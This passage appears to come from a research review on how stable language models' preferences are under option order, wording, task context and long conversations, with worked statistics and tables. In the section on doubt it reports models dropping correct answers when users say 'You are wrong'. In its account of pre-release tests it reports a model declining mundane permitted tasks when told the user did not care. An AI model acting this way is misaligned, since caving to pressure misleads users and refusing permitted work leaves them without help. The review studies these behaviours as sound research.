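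The number of cycles did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Among the Llama 2 base models, it rose from 5 in 300 trios at 7 billion parameters to 28 at 13 billion and 32 at 70 billion. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model had only 17, and Qwen 3 30B had more than any of them.

### What a mixture would mean for "unstable"

If a model's choices come from a mixture, its replies vary while the rankings behind them stay the same. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* asked participants to choose between each pair of five items 15 times, then tested whether a mixture of rankings could explain the choices. As the title indicates, people's preferences can change from one choice to the next without being incoherent.

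In a language model, a mixture of rankings would look like sampling noise when one prompt is repeated, and it could also make the win rates structurally incoherent. Extra trials would reveal only the share of replies that follow each ranking, not one true ranking, so an evaluator would need to report those shares. If 80% of replies favor protecting children and 20% favor protecting executives, the average ranking puts children first, but one user in five gets the opposite advice.

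It would also matter how long a ranking lasts. Chawla and colleagues' data consist of separate choices, so they can't show whether a model keeps one ranking throughout a conversation or draws a new one for each answer. Suppose a model has the rankings of Condorcet's three voters in equal shares, and a user asks it about all three pairs of projects. Its answers will form a cycle one-third of the time if it draws a new ranking for each answer, and never if it keeps the same one. A researcher could run this test, but would have to make sure that the model wasn't just making its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

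Whether the model keeps one ranking or draws a new one for each offer affects whether someone could exploit it, as the dean exploited the candidate with the three contracts. Suppose the model starts with the library and can pay to swap it for the pool, then the pool for the park, and then the park for the library. If it draws a new ranking for each offer, it accepts each swap with 67% probability and can keep paying to repeat the cycle indefinitely. If it keeps one ranking, it stops after two swaps at most.

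## How much do wording and option order change the answer?

Swapping the order of two options can change anywhere from almost none to most of a language model's answers, depending on the model and how close the options are in value. Larger models tend to be steadier when one option is clearly better, but there is little sign that they are steadier when the options are nearly equal.

### The swap test

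The standard way to test prompt sensitivity is to swap the two options and count how often the model picks a different option. If it picks the same option in both orders, it prefers that option. If it picks whichever option is labeled A both times, the position or the label decided the answer.

Some tests also let the model call the options equal. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) sorts each pair by whether the model picks the same option in both orders, picks the same position in both, calls the options equal in both, or calls them equal in only one. Four models each judged 1,200 pairs. When they had to pick a winner, GPT-OSS-120B chose the same position in both orders for 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 53%.

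A model choosing at random would also pick the same slot in both orders for half of all pairs, so a high rate could be sampling noise. The direction of the picks helps to separate noise from bias, because noise produces A twice about as often as B twice, while a bias produces mostly one of them. Repeating each prompt without a swap gives a baseline, which is useful because results can vary between runs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in a second run of the same comparison that day. Across 27 runs with various models, position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%.

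*STONIC* (2026) found a significant position effect in all 18 model configurations that qualified for the test. Ten were biased towards the first position and eight against it, so no single correction works for every model.

Swapping two options usually changes both which one comes first and which one is called "A". To separate the two effects, a researcher can move the labels while keeping the order. *GYROval* (2026) reviews earlier experiments of this kind, including one in which the label mattered more than the position and another that found a bias towards "A" in 43 models even with the order randomised. Chawla and colleagues used random labels to avoid this problem. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) asked 59 model versions to choose among meaningless identifiers, so any lopsided pattern had to come from the labels, the positions or chance.

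Rewording is harder to test because a small change can alter the question. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) suggests that asking which item a model would "select first", instead of which it prefers, may favour items that come earlier in the alphabet. In yes-or-no questions, a model that approves of something should answer yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?". If it answers yes to both, the cause could be a tendency to agree, to say "yes" or to choose whichever answer the prompt lists first. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that all three tendencies favour the same answer in an ordinary yes-or-no question, so reversing the question can't separate them.

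### Weak preference or indifference?

A model that picks A, the option listed first, in both orders may look indifferent but still prefer one of the options. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) gives an example, adapted here to the library and the park. Suppose the model values the library at 5.1 and the park at 5, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0, the model picks the library when the library comes first (5.3 to 5) and the park when the park comes first (5.2 to 5.1).

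Adding random noise to the first option's value reveals the preference for the library. If the noise is uniform between -0.4 and 0.4, the library wins 87.5% of trials when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, an average of 62.5%. Yin and colleagues therefore ask about each pair in both orders at two temperatures.

| Temperature 0 | Temperature 1, both orders pooled | Classification |
|---|---|---|
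| The same option wins in both orders | That option wins more than 50% | Robust preference |
| The same position wins in both orders | One option wins more than 50% | Fragile preference |
| The same position wins in both orders | Each option wins 50% | Indifference |

The study tested three small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) on résumés and on paint colours for a child's room, each in four tiers of quality. For colours at temperature 0, every model picked the same position at least 98% of the time in every tier. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 combinations of model and tier showed a significant preference for one colour. For most of these colours, it would therefore be wrong to treat always picking A as a way of expressing indifference, as Mazeika and colleagues do.

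The models favoured the first résumé when both were good and the second when both were poor, so a correction for order bias based on good résumés could make the results for poor ones worse.

Raising the temperature helps less when the position bias is strong. If the library wins 99% of trials as option A and 3% as option B, its average of 51% is hard to distinguish from a tie. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reported this problem in a Claude Opus model, whose near-even answers to eight questions of taste could have come from indifference or from always picking the same position.

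If a researcher can read the model's probabilities, averaging the log-odds works better. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives 4.6 for 99% and −3.5 for 3%. Their average is 0.56, which corresponds to a win rate of 64%. Averaging cancels the bias exactly if the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds of option A in both orders. Buchanan and Foster make this assumption when they estimate attitudes to risk from models' internal scores.

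### Close options flip most

Although Buchanan and Foster's models ranked investments almost perfectly transitively, an investment's position could change the value a model attached to it. The researchers tested for this by offering the same investment as both A and B. An unbiased model should give each label the same probability. The score is

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

so a model that picks A 70% of the time scores 0.6. This was one of the two weakest results among their six tests.

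The two findings are compatible because a bias of this size reverses only close choices. The next table shows how often the model that picks A 70% of the time between identical options would pick A when it prefers one option, if its bias stayed the same.

| Win rate of the better option without bias | As A | As B | Same choice in both orders at temperature 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 30% | No |
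| 60% | 78% | 39% | No |
| 80% | 90% | 63% | Yes |
| 95% | 98% | 89% | Yes |

If most of the investments in a test are far apart, their ranking will hold up despite the bias, but a test made up of close pairs will make the same model look much worse. In a benchmark that @LechMazur (2026) posted in April, models judged two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model reversed its choice in 45% of decisive pairs. GPT-5.4 did so in 66%, more than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

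*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found a similar contrast within one experiment. On control pairs, where one response was better or the two were equal, the models answered correctly every time in both orders. On the 1,345 pairs in which the criteria conflicted, five models picked the same response in both orders only 5% to 13% of the time, and the others never did.

A flip rate therefore depends on the options as well as the model. Comparing a small model's flip rate with a large model's is fair only if both were given the same options. Even then, the large model may flip less because it distinguishes the options more clearly, while its position bias is just as strong.

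### Personality ratings from 1 to 405 billion parameters

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of size and prompt sensitivity, but it measured ratings instead of choices. It collected over two million responses from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. In its test, PERSIST, the model rates from 1 to 5 how well each of 71 statements, such as "Is talkative", applies to it. The statements come from two human personality questionnaires. The size comparison covers 23 models, up to Llama 3.1 405B, because the very largest models were used only in the experiments on reasoning.

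Tosato and colleagues put the statements in 250 random orders at temperature 0 and calculated the standard deviation of each statement's ratings. The standard deviation fell as models grew, but it stayed above 0.3 even in models with more than 400 billion parameters.

A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3. Tosato and colleagues warn that ratings two or three standard deviations from the mean could amount to sudden shifts in behaviour. The 5 here is three standard deviations from the mean but only one point from the usual answer. An average standard deviation of 0.3 could also come from a few statements whose ratings vary widely and many whose ratings don't vary at all.

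Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement with model size may be an artefact of the rating scale. Larger models gave more extreme ratings, and a rating of 5 cannot go any higher.

The shuffling also differs from a swap test, which reverses two options shown together. The model rated the statements one at a time in a single conversation, so shuffling changed which questions and answers came before each statement. The result is therefore closer to context dependence than to option-order bias.

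Large models did less well when statements were reworded. The researchers wrote 100 versions of each statement and compared how much the answers varied with how much they varied from shuffling the answer options alone. Rewording added significantly to the variation in the four models above 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones. The small models already varied more under shuffling, which may have left less for rewording to add.

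When models could see their earlier answers in the conversation, the four large ones became more consistent and the small ones became much less consistent. The researchers report a p-value below 0.001 for the large models, but their test (a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test) can't give a value below 0.125 with four data points. They must have counted individual statements as data points, so the result is weak evidence about other large models.

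Reasoning increased the variation in most cases. The variation rose with the amount of reasoning in the GPT-OSS models and was higher with reasoning than without in the Qwen 3, DeepSeek and Claude models. However, these experiments used a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models perform poorly at 0. Two runs can diverge at many points in a long sampled chain of thought, so the extra variation could be mostly sampling noise.

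Personality questionnaires provide only indirect evidence about preferences. A few statements describe a preference, such as "Prefers work that is routine", but the model never has to give up one thing for another. Its ratings can also change when its choices would not. For example, if it rates a library 5 in one run and 4 in the next, and a park 2 in both, it would choose the library each time. The questionnaires have not been formally validated for language models, although rewriting the statements to suit a chatbot left the variation about the same. PERSIST is good evidence that larger models describe themselves more consistently, but much weaker evidence that they choose more consistently.

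### Order and labels in 30 models

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts also set a time horizon, which acts as a deadline for the money to arrive. Each model answered 960 prompts that varied the deadline, the larger sum, the scenario, the option order and the labels.

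The table shows how often four of the models gave the same answer after the two options changed places.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 month | 29% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 65% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

At two years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct always picked whichever option came first, but at ten years it was completely stable, so no single figure describes its sensitivity to order.

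With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum arrives in time, so the question has a right answer. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and several other leading models almost always chose it, while most open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer did so less than half the time. Capability clearly helps here, but it helps models work out which sum will arrive in time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that even here the Claude models followed a simple rule of picking the earlier payment whenever the deadline was under ten years.

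Without a deadline, either choice is defensible, and the advantage of the leading models largely disappears.

| Model | Chose the later sum when it came second | Chose the later sum when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning off) | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |

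Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far more capable than a model with 4 billion parameters, but option order decided most of its answers. The comparison makes small models look somewhat more stable than they typically are, because Rios-Sialer and colleagues chose Qwen3-4B-Instruct as their main subject partly for its stability, noting that models of similar size drift.

Changing the labels from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y" had less effect. Most models were nearly perfectly stable at deadlines of six months and ten years, and several were less stable at deadlines in between. But x still comes before y, so a model that favours the earlier letter would pass this test.

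### Five stories about the same conflict

Lee (2026) tested a broader kind of rewording in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, which collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models. Each choice was between two values, two kinds of evidence or two sources of information. For each conflict, such as security against self-direction in a hospital, the model wrote five different dilemmas and made a choice in each. All five choices agreed in 57.4% to 69.2% of cases, depending on the model. When Lee repeated some of the prompts three or four weeks later, 91.7% to 98.6% of the answers matched the originals.

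Lee concludes that the models are sensitive to framing and that little of the disagreement is random. But the two sets of figures exaggerate the difference, because five answers are less likely to all agree than two. If a model gave its usual answer with the same probability in every dilemma, five choices agreeing 57.4% to 69.2% of the time would mean that any two agree about 81% to 87% of the time. That is still lower than the retest figures, so the stories do affect the choices.

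A new story can give a model a good reason to choose differently, so this isn't purely prompt sensitivity. For example, a model might reasonably put security first when a patient is violent and self-direction first when a patient refuses treatment. Lee's results also can't show an effect of model size, because most of the eight models were small or fast versions from different companies.

### Why two studies reached opposite conclusions

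Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reported that language models were relatively consistent on questions about values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan et al., 2025) found high instability. The models are now old, but the disagreement is still useful because the two studies varied different things and judged the results against different baselines.

Moore and colleagues asked models 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations. Models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. The 165 people in the study were also less consistent on some topics than on others.

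Khan and colleagues tested whether a survey can show which culture a model's values resemble by varying how the questions were presented and checking whether the measured resemblance changed. This is a much stricter standard than checking whether the model's opinions stay roughly the same. Suppose two countries average 3.2 and 3.5 on a five-point question, and a change of format moves a model's answer from 3.1 to 3.6. The shift is only an eighth of the scale, so the model's opinion looks fairly stable, but the country it most resembles has changed.

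Both conclusions can therefore be true. A model may keep roughly the same opinion under rewording and still be too unstable for fine comparisons.

### Does size help?

Larger models seem more consistent when the choice is clear, but the effect of size on position bias itself is uncertain. Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects became rarer as models grew, and the results with deadlines suggest the same. We would expect both results if larger models had stronger preferences between the options but the same position bias.

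When models judge the same options, the larger one is often less stable. DeepSeek-V3.1 has more than five times as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B and flipped more than twice as often when judging summaries. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), models chose which of two attributes a future update should improve. Reordering the options had almost no effect on Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.6-Terra, but it changed the winner in nearly half of decisive pairs for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Sonnet 5. Gemma and Qwen are about the same size, so the difference must come from something in their training.

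Newer models aren't reliably less sensitive to order. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Wu and Griffiths found stronger position biases in newer models than in their predecessors. However, they studied the order of evidence before a judgment, and the order of options may have a different effect.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of model size. PERSIST comes closest, with several sizes from each of five model families, but it measured ratings rather than choices. The test with two identical investments would be a better way to track position bias across sizes within a family, because a larger model can't improve its score by being better at telling the options apart.

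## Do preferences hold when the task or the conversation changes?

A model's broad preferences mostly hold when the task changes, but its choices between options of similar value often shift. Trhlik and colleagues found this in five models, and the most capable, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed the most shifts. This is weak evidence that instability grows with capability, because a shift is easier to detect in a model that answers decisively. Studies of long conversations disagree about the effect of model size, partly for the same reason.

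### One question, five tasks

Trhlik and colleagues placed each forced choice between two lines of instruction. The line before the options names a task, such as "You are writing a reddit post." The line after them tells the model to write the post and state which option it prefers. The model can write up to 768 tokens before it names its choice. Other versions use a news article, a school essay or a script for a vlog (video diary). A neutral version asks the question without a writing task.

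No version tells the model to play a character. The vlog script comes closest, because the model writes it in the first person for the user to speak.

### Ranking countries

Trhlik and colleagues' first experiment follows up an audit of GPT-4o-mini by Kerche and colleagues, who concluded that the model has a built-in bias towards the richer countries of the Global North. The experiment used 15 countries and six questions. Four questions are matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people. The other two, about democracy and life expectancy, can be checked against published figures. Each model answered 126,000 prompts.

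For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of the five contexts, for 300 tests in all. They left out the roughly 20% of trials in which the answer changed with the order of the options. The model's choices differed significantly between the two contexts in 37% of the tests. For Llama 3.3 70B only, they also measured the effects of rewording the instructions and changing the temperature.

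| What changed | Significant tests on Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|
| Task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

About 5% of these tests would be significant by chance alone, so the result for temperature is what we would expect if temperature had no effect. The rewording was mild, such as "composing" for "writing", and a more thorough rewrite might have had a larger effect.

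The 37% figure probably misses some changes. The test adds up the shifts across all 105 pairs of countries, so a shift towards the first country in one pair can cancel out a shift towards the second country in another. When the researchers tested each country's rank separately, it changed significantly between at least two contexts in 76.7% of the combinations of country and question.

The bias towards the Global North also depended on the task. On matters of taste, Llama 3.3 70B placed northern countries an average of 2.7 ranks above southern ones in the neutral version, but only 0.7 in vlog scripts. All five models favored northern countries more than they did on average in the neutral version, and less in vlogs. On democracy and life expectancy, Llama 3.3 70B ranked every northern country above every southern one in all five contexts.

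### Ranking 50 outcomes

The second experiment used 50 outcomes from the study by Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes concerned money, human lives, animals, the power of AI systems, the model's own survival and world events. The researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs in each context and fitted a separate set of Thurstonian utilities for each context.

The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. That share is high partly because each outcome was compared across ten pairs of contexts, and a change in any pair counted. Most changes were small. The average move was 2.5 places out of 50, which barely affects the correlation in a list that runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

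Small shifts in preferences can still reverse an important choice. When writing school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing vlog scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

Outcomes about animals and human lives moved the most, and world events the least. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that preferences depend most on context when a choice has the least objective basis. The spacing between the outcomes' utilities could also explain much of this pattern. The 14 outcomes about human lives differ only in the region and in whether someone avoids death or gains a year of healthy life, so a slight change in utility can reorder them. Nuclear war, one of the world events, has few outcomes close enough in utility to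 swap places with it.

### How much do exchange rates change?

Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates between human lives. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether rates like these hold across tasks. They set the utility of "no change" to 0 and divided one outcome's utility by another's, ignoring minus signs. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, averaged over the five models.

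Ratios like these become very large when the denominator is near zero. Suppose a library has a utility of 2 in both of two contexts, while a new bench has a utility of 0.2 in one and 0.05 in the other. The library is worth 10 benches in the first context and 40 in the second, although the bench's utility changed by only 0.15. The same change in the library's utility would change the ratio by about 8%. Near-zero denominators are probably why the most extreme 5% of pairs shifted at least 38-fold on average, and at least 155-fold in Mistral Small 4.

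Ignoring minus signs can also hide a change. If an outcome's utility goes from −0.5 to 0.5, the calculation shows no shift, even though the outcome has gone from worse than the status quo to better than it.

The rates between money and human lives are more reliable, because $1 million and $100 million should both be well above zero. The highest of these rates was still about 1.9 times the lowest. Some of that gap is noise, since five estimates will differ even if the true rate is constant. Fitting the utilities several times within one context would show how much of the gap is noise.

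### Are more capable models more sensitive to context?

Trhlik and colleagues write that sensitivity to context appears to track capability, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most significant shifts and Llama 3.1 8B the fewest. But Claude's lead largely disappears when the models are compared by how far their outcomes moved instead of by how many shifts were significant.

| Model | Significant country tests (of 60) | Outcomes that changed rank significantly | Average move (of 50 places) | Median shift in exchange rates |
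|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 44% | 2.7 | 1.69× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.9 | 2.49× |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 70% | 3.0 | 2.33× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 60% | 1.5 | 2.15× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 2.6 | 3.68× |

Five models from four developers can't establish a trend with scale. The two Llama models are the closest to a fair comparison. The larger one had more significant shifts, but its outcomes moved only slightly more than half as far as the smaller one's.

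Noise can produce this pattern. Suppose a change of task turns a slight preference for the library into an equally slight preference for the park. In a decisive model, the library's win rate might fall from 84% to 16%, which 20 trials in each context would easily detect. If a second model's values changed by the same amount but its answers were ten times noisier, the rate would fall only from 54% to 46%. The same number of trials would almost never detect that change, so the noisier model would look more stable.

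Claude's results on life expectancy show how sensitive the test is when a model is decisive. Six of its ten comparisons between contexts were significant, but in 104 of the 105 pairs of countries, Claude picked the same country in every context, in every trial that passed the check for option order. All six differences must therefore come from the remaining pair, Saudi Arabia and the United States, whose life expectancies are close. If Claude favoured one of them in two contexts and the other in the other three, exactly six comparisons would differ.

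The number of significant tests also depends heavily on the setup. When Llama 3.3 70B had to answer without writing anything first, its total rose from 22 to 41, above Claude's 33. Trhlik and colleagues attribute the rise to more consistent answers, since the share of choices that stayed the same when the options were swapped went from 81.6% to 87.7%. They didn't run this version of the country experiment on Claude.

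Some of Claude's shifts were large. In Reddit posts, it ranked debts and a crash in American house prices much higher than in other contexts. It also kept only 72% of its country choices in Reddit posts when the options were swapped, compared with 89% to 92% in the other four contexts. But in a third experiment, where nine models wrote freely on 100 topics, Claude's place in rankings of emotion and personality changed less across contexts than any other model's, though the differences between models were tiny.

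A larger group of models shows no clear pattern. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between money soon and more money later, framing the choice in eight ways. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points while others barely changed, and the direction of the shift differed between model families. One framing emphasised long-term thinking, so some of these shifts may reflect a hint in the prompt.

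### Writing for an audience

A model that praises Brazil in a vlog and Switzerland in an essay may be writing what each audience expects while its own preferences stay the same. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user wants, but they argue that their conclusion holds either way.

That is true for someone who needs to predict the content of a news article. Which explanation is right matters more if the model will act on its choices, for example by deciding where to send aid. If the model is only imitating a kind of text, its choices in a vlog script are weak evidence of what it would do with a budget.

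The five models lean the same way in vlogs, which fits imitation, since they presumably learned from similar texts what vloggers tend to praise. But the shifts don't depend on drafting the text, because Llama 3.3 70B still changed its choices when it only had to give a label, as long as the prompt said it was writing a Reddit post. A better test would be to ask the model to draft a vlog and, while doing so, make a choice that its viewers would never see. If that choice also shifted, imitation would be a less likely explanation.

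Removing the task creates another context rather than revealing a truer preference. In the neutral version, the models wrote in a formal style and hedged more than in any other context. Their utility rankings also differed from those in other contexts, and only the Reddit rankings differed more from the rest. Mazeika and colleagues measured preferences with a similar neutral prompt, so their utilities also describe behaviour in one particular context.

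### Values after an unrelated conversation

A model can also answer the same question differently after an unrelated conversation. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues tested this in *Stick to your Role!* (2024) on 21 models that are now old. Another copy of the model played a human user and started a conversation about grammar, chess, history, a poem or a joke. After a few messages, the model answered a questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and power. The researchers then correlated the model's ranking of the ten values after one topic with its ranking after another.

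The correlations ranged from 0.84 for an instruction-trained Mixtral model to nearly zero for the weakest model. In the Qwen family they rose with size, from 0.18 at 7 billion parameters to 0.73 at 72 billion, but the larger Qwen models had also trained on more text. The Llama 2 models, which all trained on the same amount, mostly scored low at every size. Kovač and colleagues draw no strong conclusion about size and suspect that training data matters more. A model that answers at random would also score about zero, so some of the low scores may reflect random answers rather than the effect of the conversation.

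Longer conversations had a different effect when Mixtral played 60 characters from Tolkien's books. The researchers checked whether the characters who valued something most after one topic also valued it most after another. This correlation fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43, yet each character's own ranking of values stayed about as consistent as before. Further analysis confirmed that the characters were drifting towards the same set of values, which can explain both results. Testing each character separately would have missed this change.

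### Do larger models drift more?

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that they do. The researchers had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal questions on topics such as friendship, regret and death. At three points they gave the model 14 psychological questionnaires covering 40 traits. They counted a trait as stable if it showed no statistically significant change.

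| Family | Stable traits (of 40), smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23 (8B), 6 (70B), 7 (405B) |
| Mixtral | 27 (8x7B), 19 (8x22B) |
| Qwen 2 | 20 (7B), 16 (72B) |

The smallest model was the most stable in every family, but Llama 3.1 405B was no less stable than the 70B version. The measure also makes noisy models look more stable, as in the country experiment, because random variation makes a real change harder to detect. It counts how many traits changed, but not by how much.

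Choi and colleagues note that the small models also took less part in the conversation. These models often declined to answer personal questions, saying they were AI systems, and explained the concept they were asked about instead. The large models invented memories and feelings, which stayed in the conversation and could influence their later answers. Because the large models had this fictional life story to develop, the result is weak evidence about whether a large assistant would change its preferences over the same number of messages.

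More recent work found more drift in a small model. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave models personas and compared the values they expressed in their first two conversations with those in the whole history. By the stricter of two criteria, 1.9% of GPT-4o's personas drifted, compared with 6.4% for the small Gemma-4-E4B, the highest rate of any model tested. This comparison understates drift because the whole history includes the first two conversations. Tosato and colleagues also found that small models' personality ratings became less consistent when the models could see their earlier answers.

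The subject of the conversation affects drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how closely three models kept to their usual assistant character, using a direction in their activations. The models moved away from it most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed close to it in conversations about coding. *Model vs. User* (2026) found that models can express a value strongly in their first reply and more mildly later, as they move towards the user's position. This happened even when nobody had instructed the assistant to favour a value.

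Two models with similar preferences can differ in how easily they are swayed, depending on how they were trained. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared models that ended training with similar political preferences but acquired them at different stages. Models that formed a clear preference in the first stage were generally harder to sway with later instructions than those that started out neutral.

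### "Are you sure?"

A user can also change a model's answer just by expressing doubt. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked a multiple-choice question and then replied "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times, without giving any new information. On maths problems, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 41% to as low as 29% when they repeatedly told it that it was wrong. When they repeated the question without expressing doubt, accuracy changed by less than three points.

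He and colleagues describe the changes with two probabilities: a, the chance that the model abandons its original answer on any turn, and r, the chance that it returns to that answer after abandoning it. In the long run, the model gives its original answer in a fraction r/(a + r) of turns. For example, if a is 10% and r is 20%, that fraction is two-thirds.

The researchers saw similar trends on 2,556 opinion questions, where they treated the model's first answer as correct. Every model therefore starts at 100%, and any change counts as a decline. It is also hard to say what a model should do when someone tells it that its opinion is wrong. Giving way may be politeness that training has encouraged. GPT-4o's accuracy declined less than that of the weaker models, but all the models in the study are old, and the researchers didn't vary size within a family.

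### Arguing both sides of a debate

A question can also presuppose its answer. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia's controversy sections. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model why it believes sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary and beneficial part of development. Another language model rates how well the two answers agree, from −2 to 2, and the average is converted to a score from 0 to 100.

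The Claude models scored between 55 and 69, and no other chat model scored above 43. Refusing both prompts counts as full agreement and refusing one counts as half, so a model that never answered would score 100. But refusals don't explain Claude's lead. If pairs with a refusal were excluded, Claude Haiku 3.5 would score about 71 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 69. Also, 24% of Sonnet 4's answers were that it lacked the information to respond, which may have raised its score.

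Larger models did better in four of the five families with a suitable comparison.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 25.2 (30B) | 42.9 (235B) |
| Llama 4 | 26.4 (Scout) | 32.6 (Maverick) |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.3 (nano) | 22.8 (standard) |
| Mistral | 16.7 (Small) | 20.0 (Large) |
| Claude 4 | 68.3 (Sonnet 4) | 66.1 (Opus 4.1) |

Newer models didn't consistently do better. GPT-5-chat scored 19.5, below the much older GPT-3.5-turbo at 26.9. Reasoning mode raised Qwen3 30B from 25 to 49 but made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4. How a developer trains a model to handle loaded questions therefore seems to matter more than the model's capability.

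A model can score low even if its values are stable. Someone preparing for a debate might want the best case for each side, and a model that supplies both is following instructions. The wording "you believe" is meant to rule out this reading, but a model may still treat the prompt as a request for an essay.

### Tests before release

Companies now run some tests of this kind themselves. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model in April 2026, Anthropic described preferences that shifted depending on who asked and how. Trhlik and colleagues cite this result but note that the test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

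The card also includes an outside assessment by Eleos AI Research, which interviewed two versions of the model 259 times. Eleos found the model much less suggestible than the older Claude Opus 4 in discussions of AI welfare. Here the more capable model held its position better, although the two models also differ in training.

In another of Eleos's tests, the model showed a preference only when the user's wishes allowed it. The model wrote cheerful corporate prose without protest when instructed to. When Eleos told it that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks but not other mundane tasks. An evaluator who gave only direct instructions would have concluded that the model had no objection to the work.

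## Do different ways of asking, and actual behaviour, reveal the same preferences?

Different ways of asking usually reveal the same strong preferences in a model, but often give different results for its weaker ones. A model's preferences also predict its advice far better than they predict the quality of its work. Most studies can't show whether these gaps change with model size or capability, and the few that offer some evidence have mixed results.

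A model can answer one kind of question consistently and still contradict those answers when asked another kind. If it puts a price on each of ten options, the prices will always give a transitive ranking, because numbers can't form a cycle. A test that uses only prices will therefore miss any cycles in the choices the model would make if it saw the options side by side.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

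The best-known contradiction of this kind is preference reversal, in which someone chooses the safer of two gambles but puts a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose the safer gamble offers a 90% chance of $10 and the riskier one a 30% chance of $30, so both are worth $9 on average. A model picks the safer gamble. In two other conversations, it says it would sell the safer gamble for no less than $8.50 and the riskier one for no less than $11. These answers form a cycle, because the model prefers the safer gamble to the riskier one, the riskier one to $10 in cash, and $10 in cash to the safer gamble.

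*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces this research to experiments on people by Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971, which Grether and Plott later popularized in economics. A 2026 experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for the same pattern. It used 28 pairs of gambles, with one gamble in each pair offering a likely small prize and the other an unlikely large one. The models chose between the two gambles and set a selling price for each in separate conversations, ten times each, at their lowest and highest reasoning settings.

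Let c be the share of trials in which a model chooses the safer gamble, and v the share in which it prices that gamble higher, with a tie counting as half. If we pair choices with prices at random, they disagree with probability

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The first part is the classic reversal and the second is its opposite. However we pair choices with prices, they must disagree at least |c − v| of the time. For a model that chooses the safer gamble in 70% of trials and prices it higher in 40%, the disagreement rate is 54% and the minimum is 30%. The table gives the averages for the four models with the main wording.

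| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
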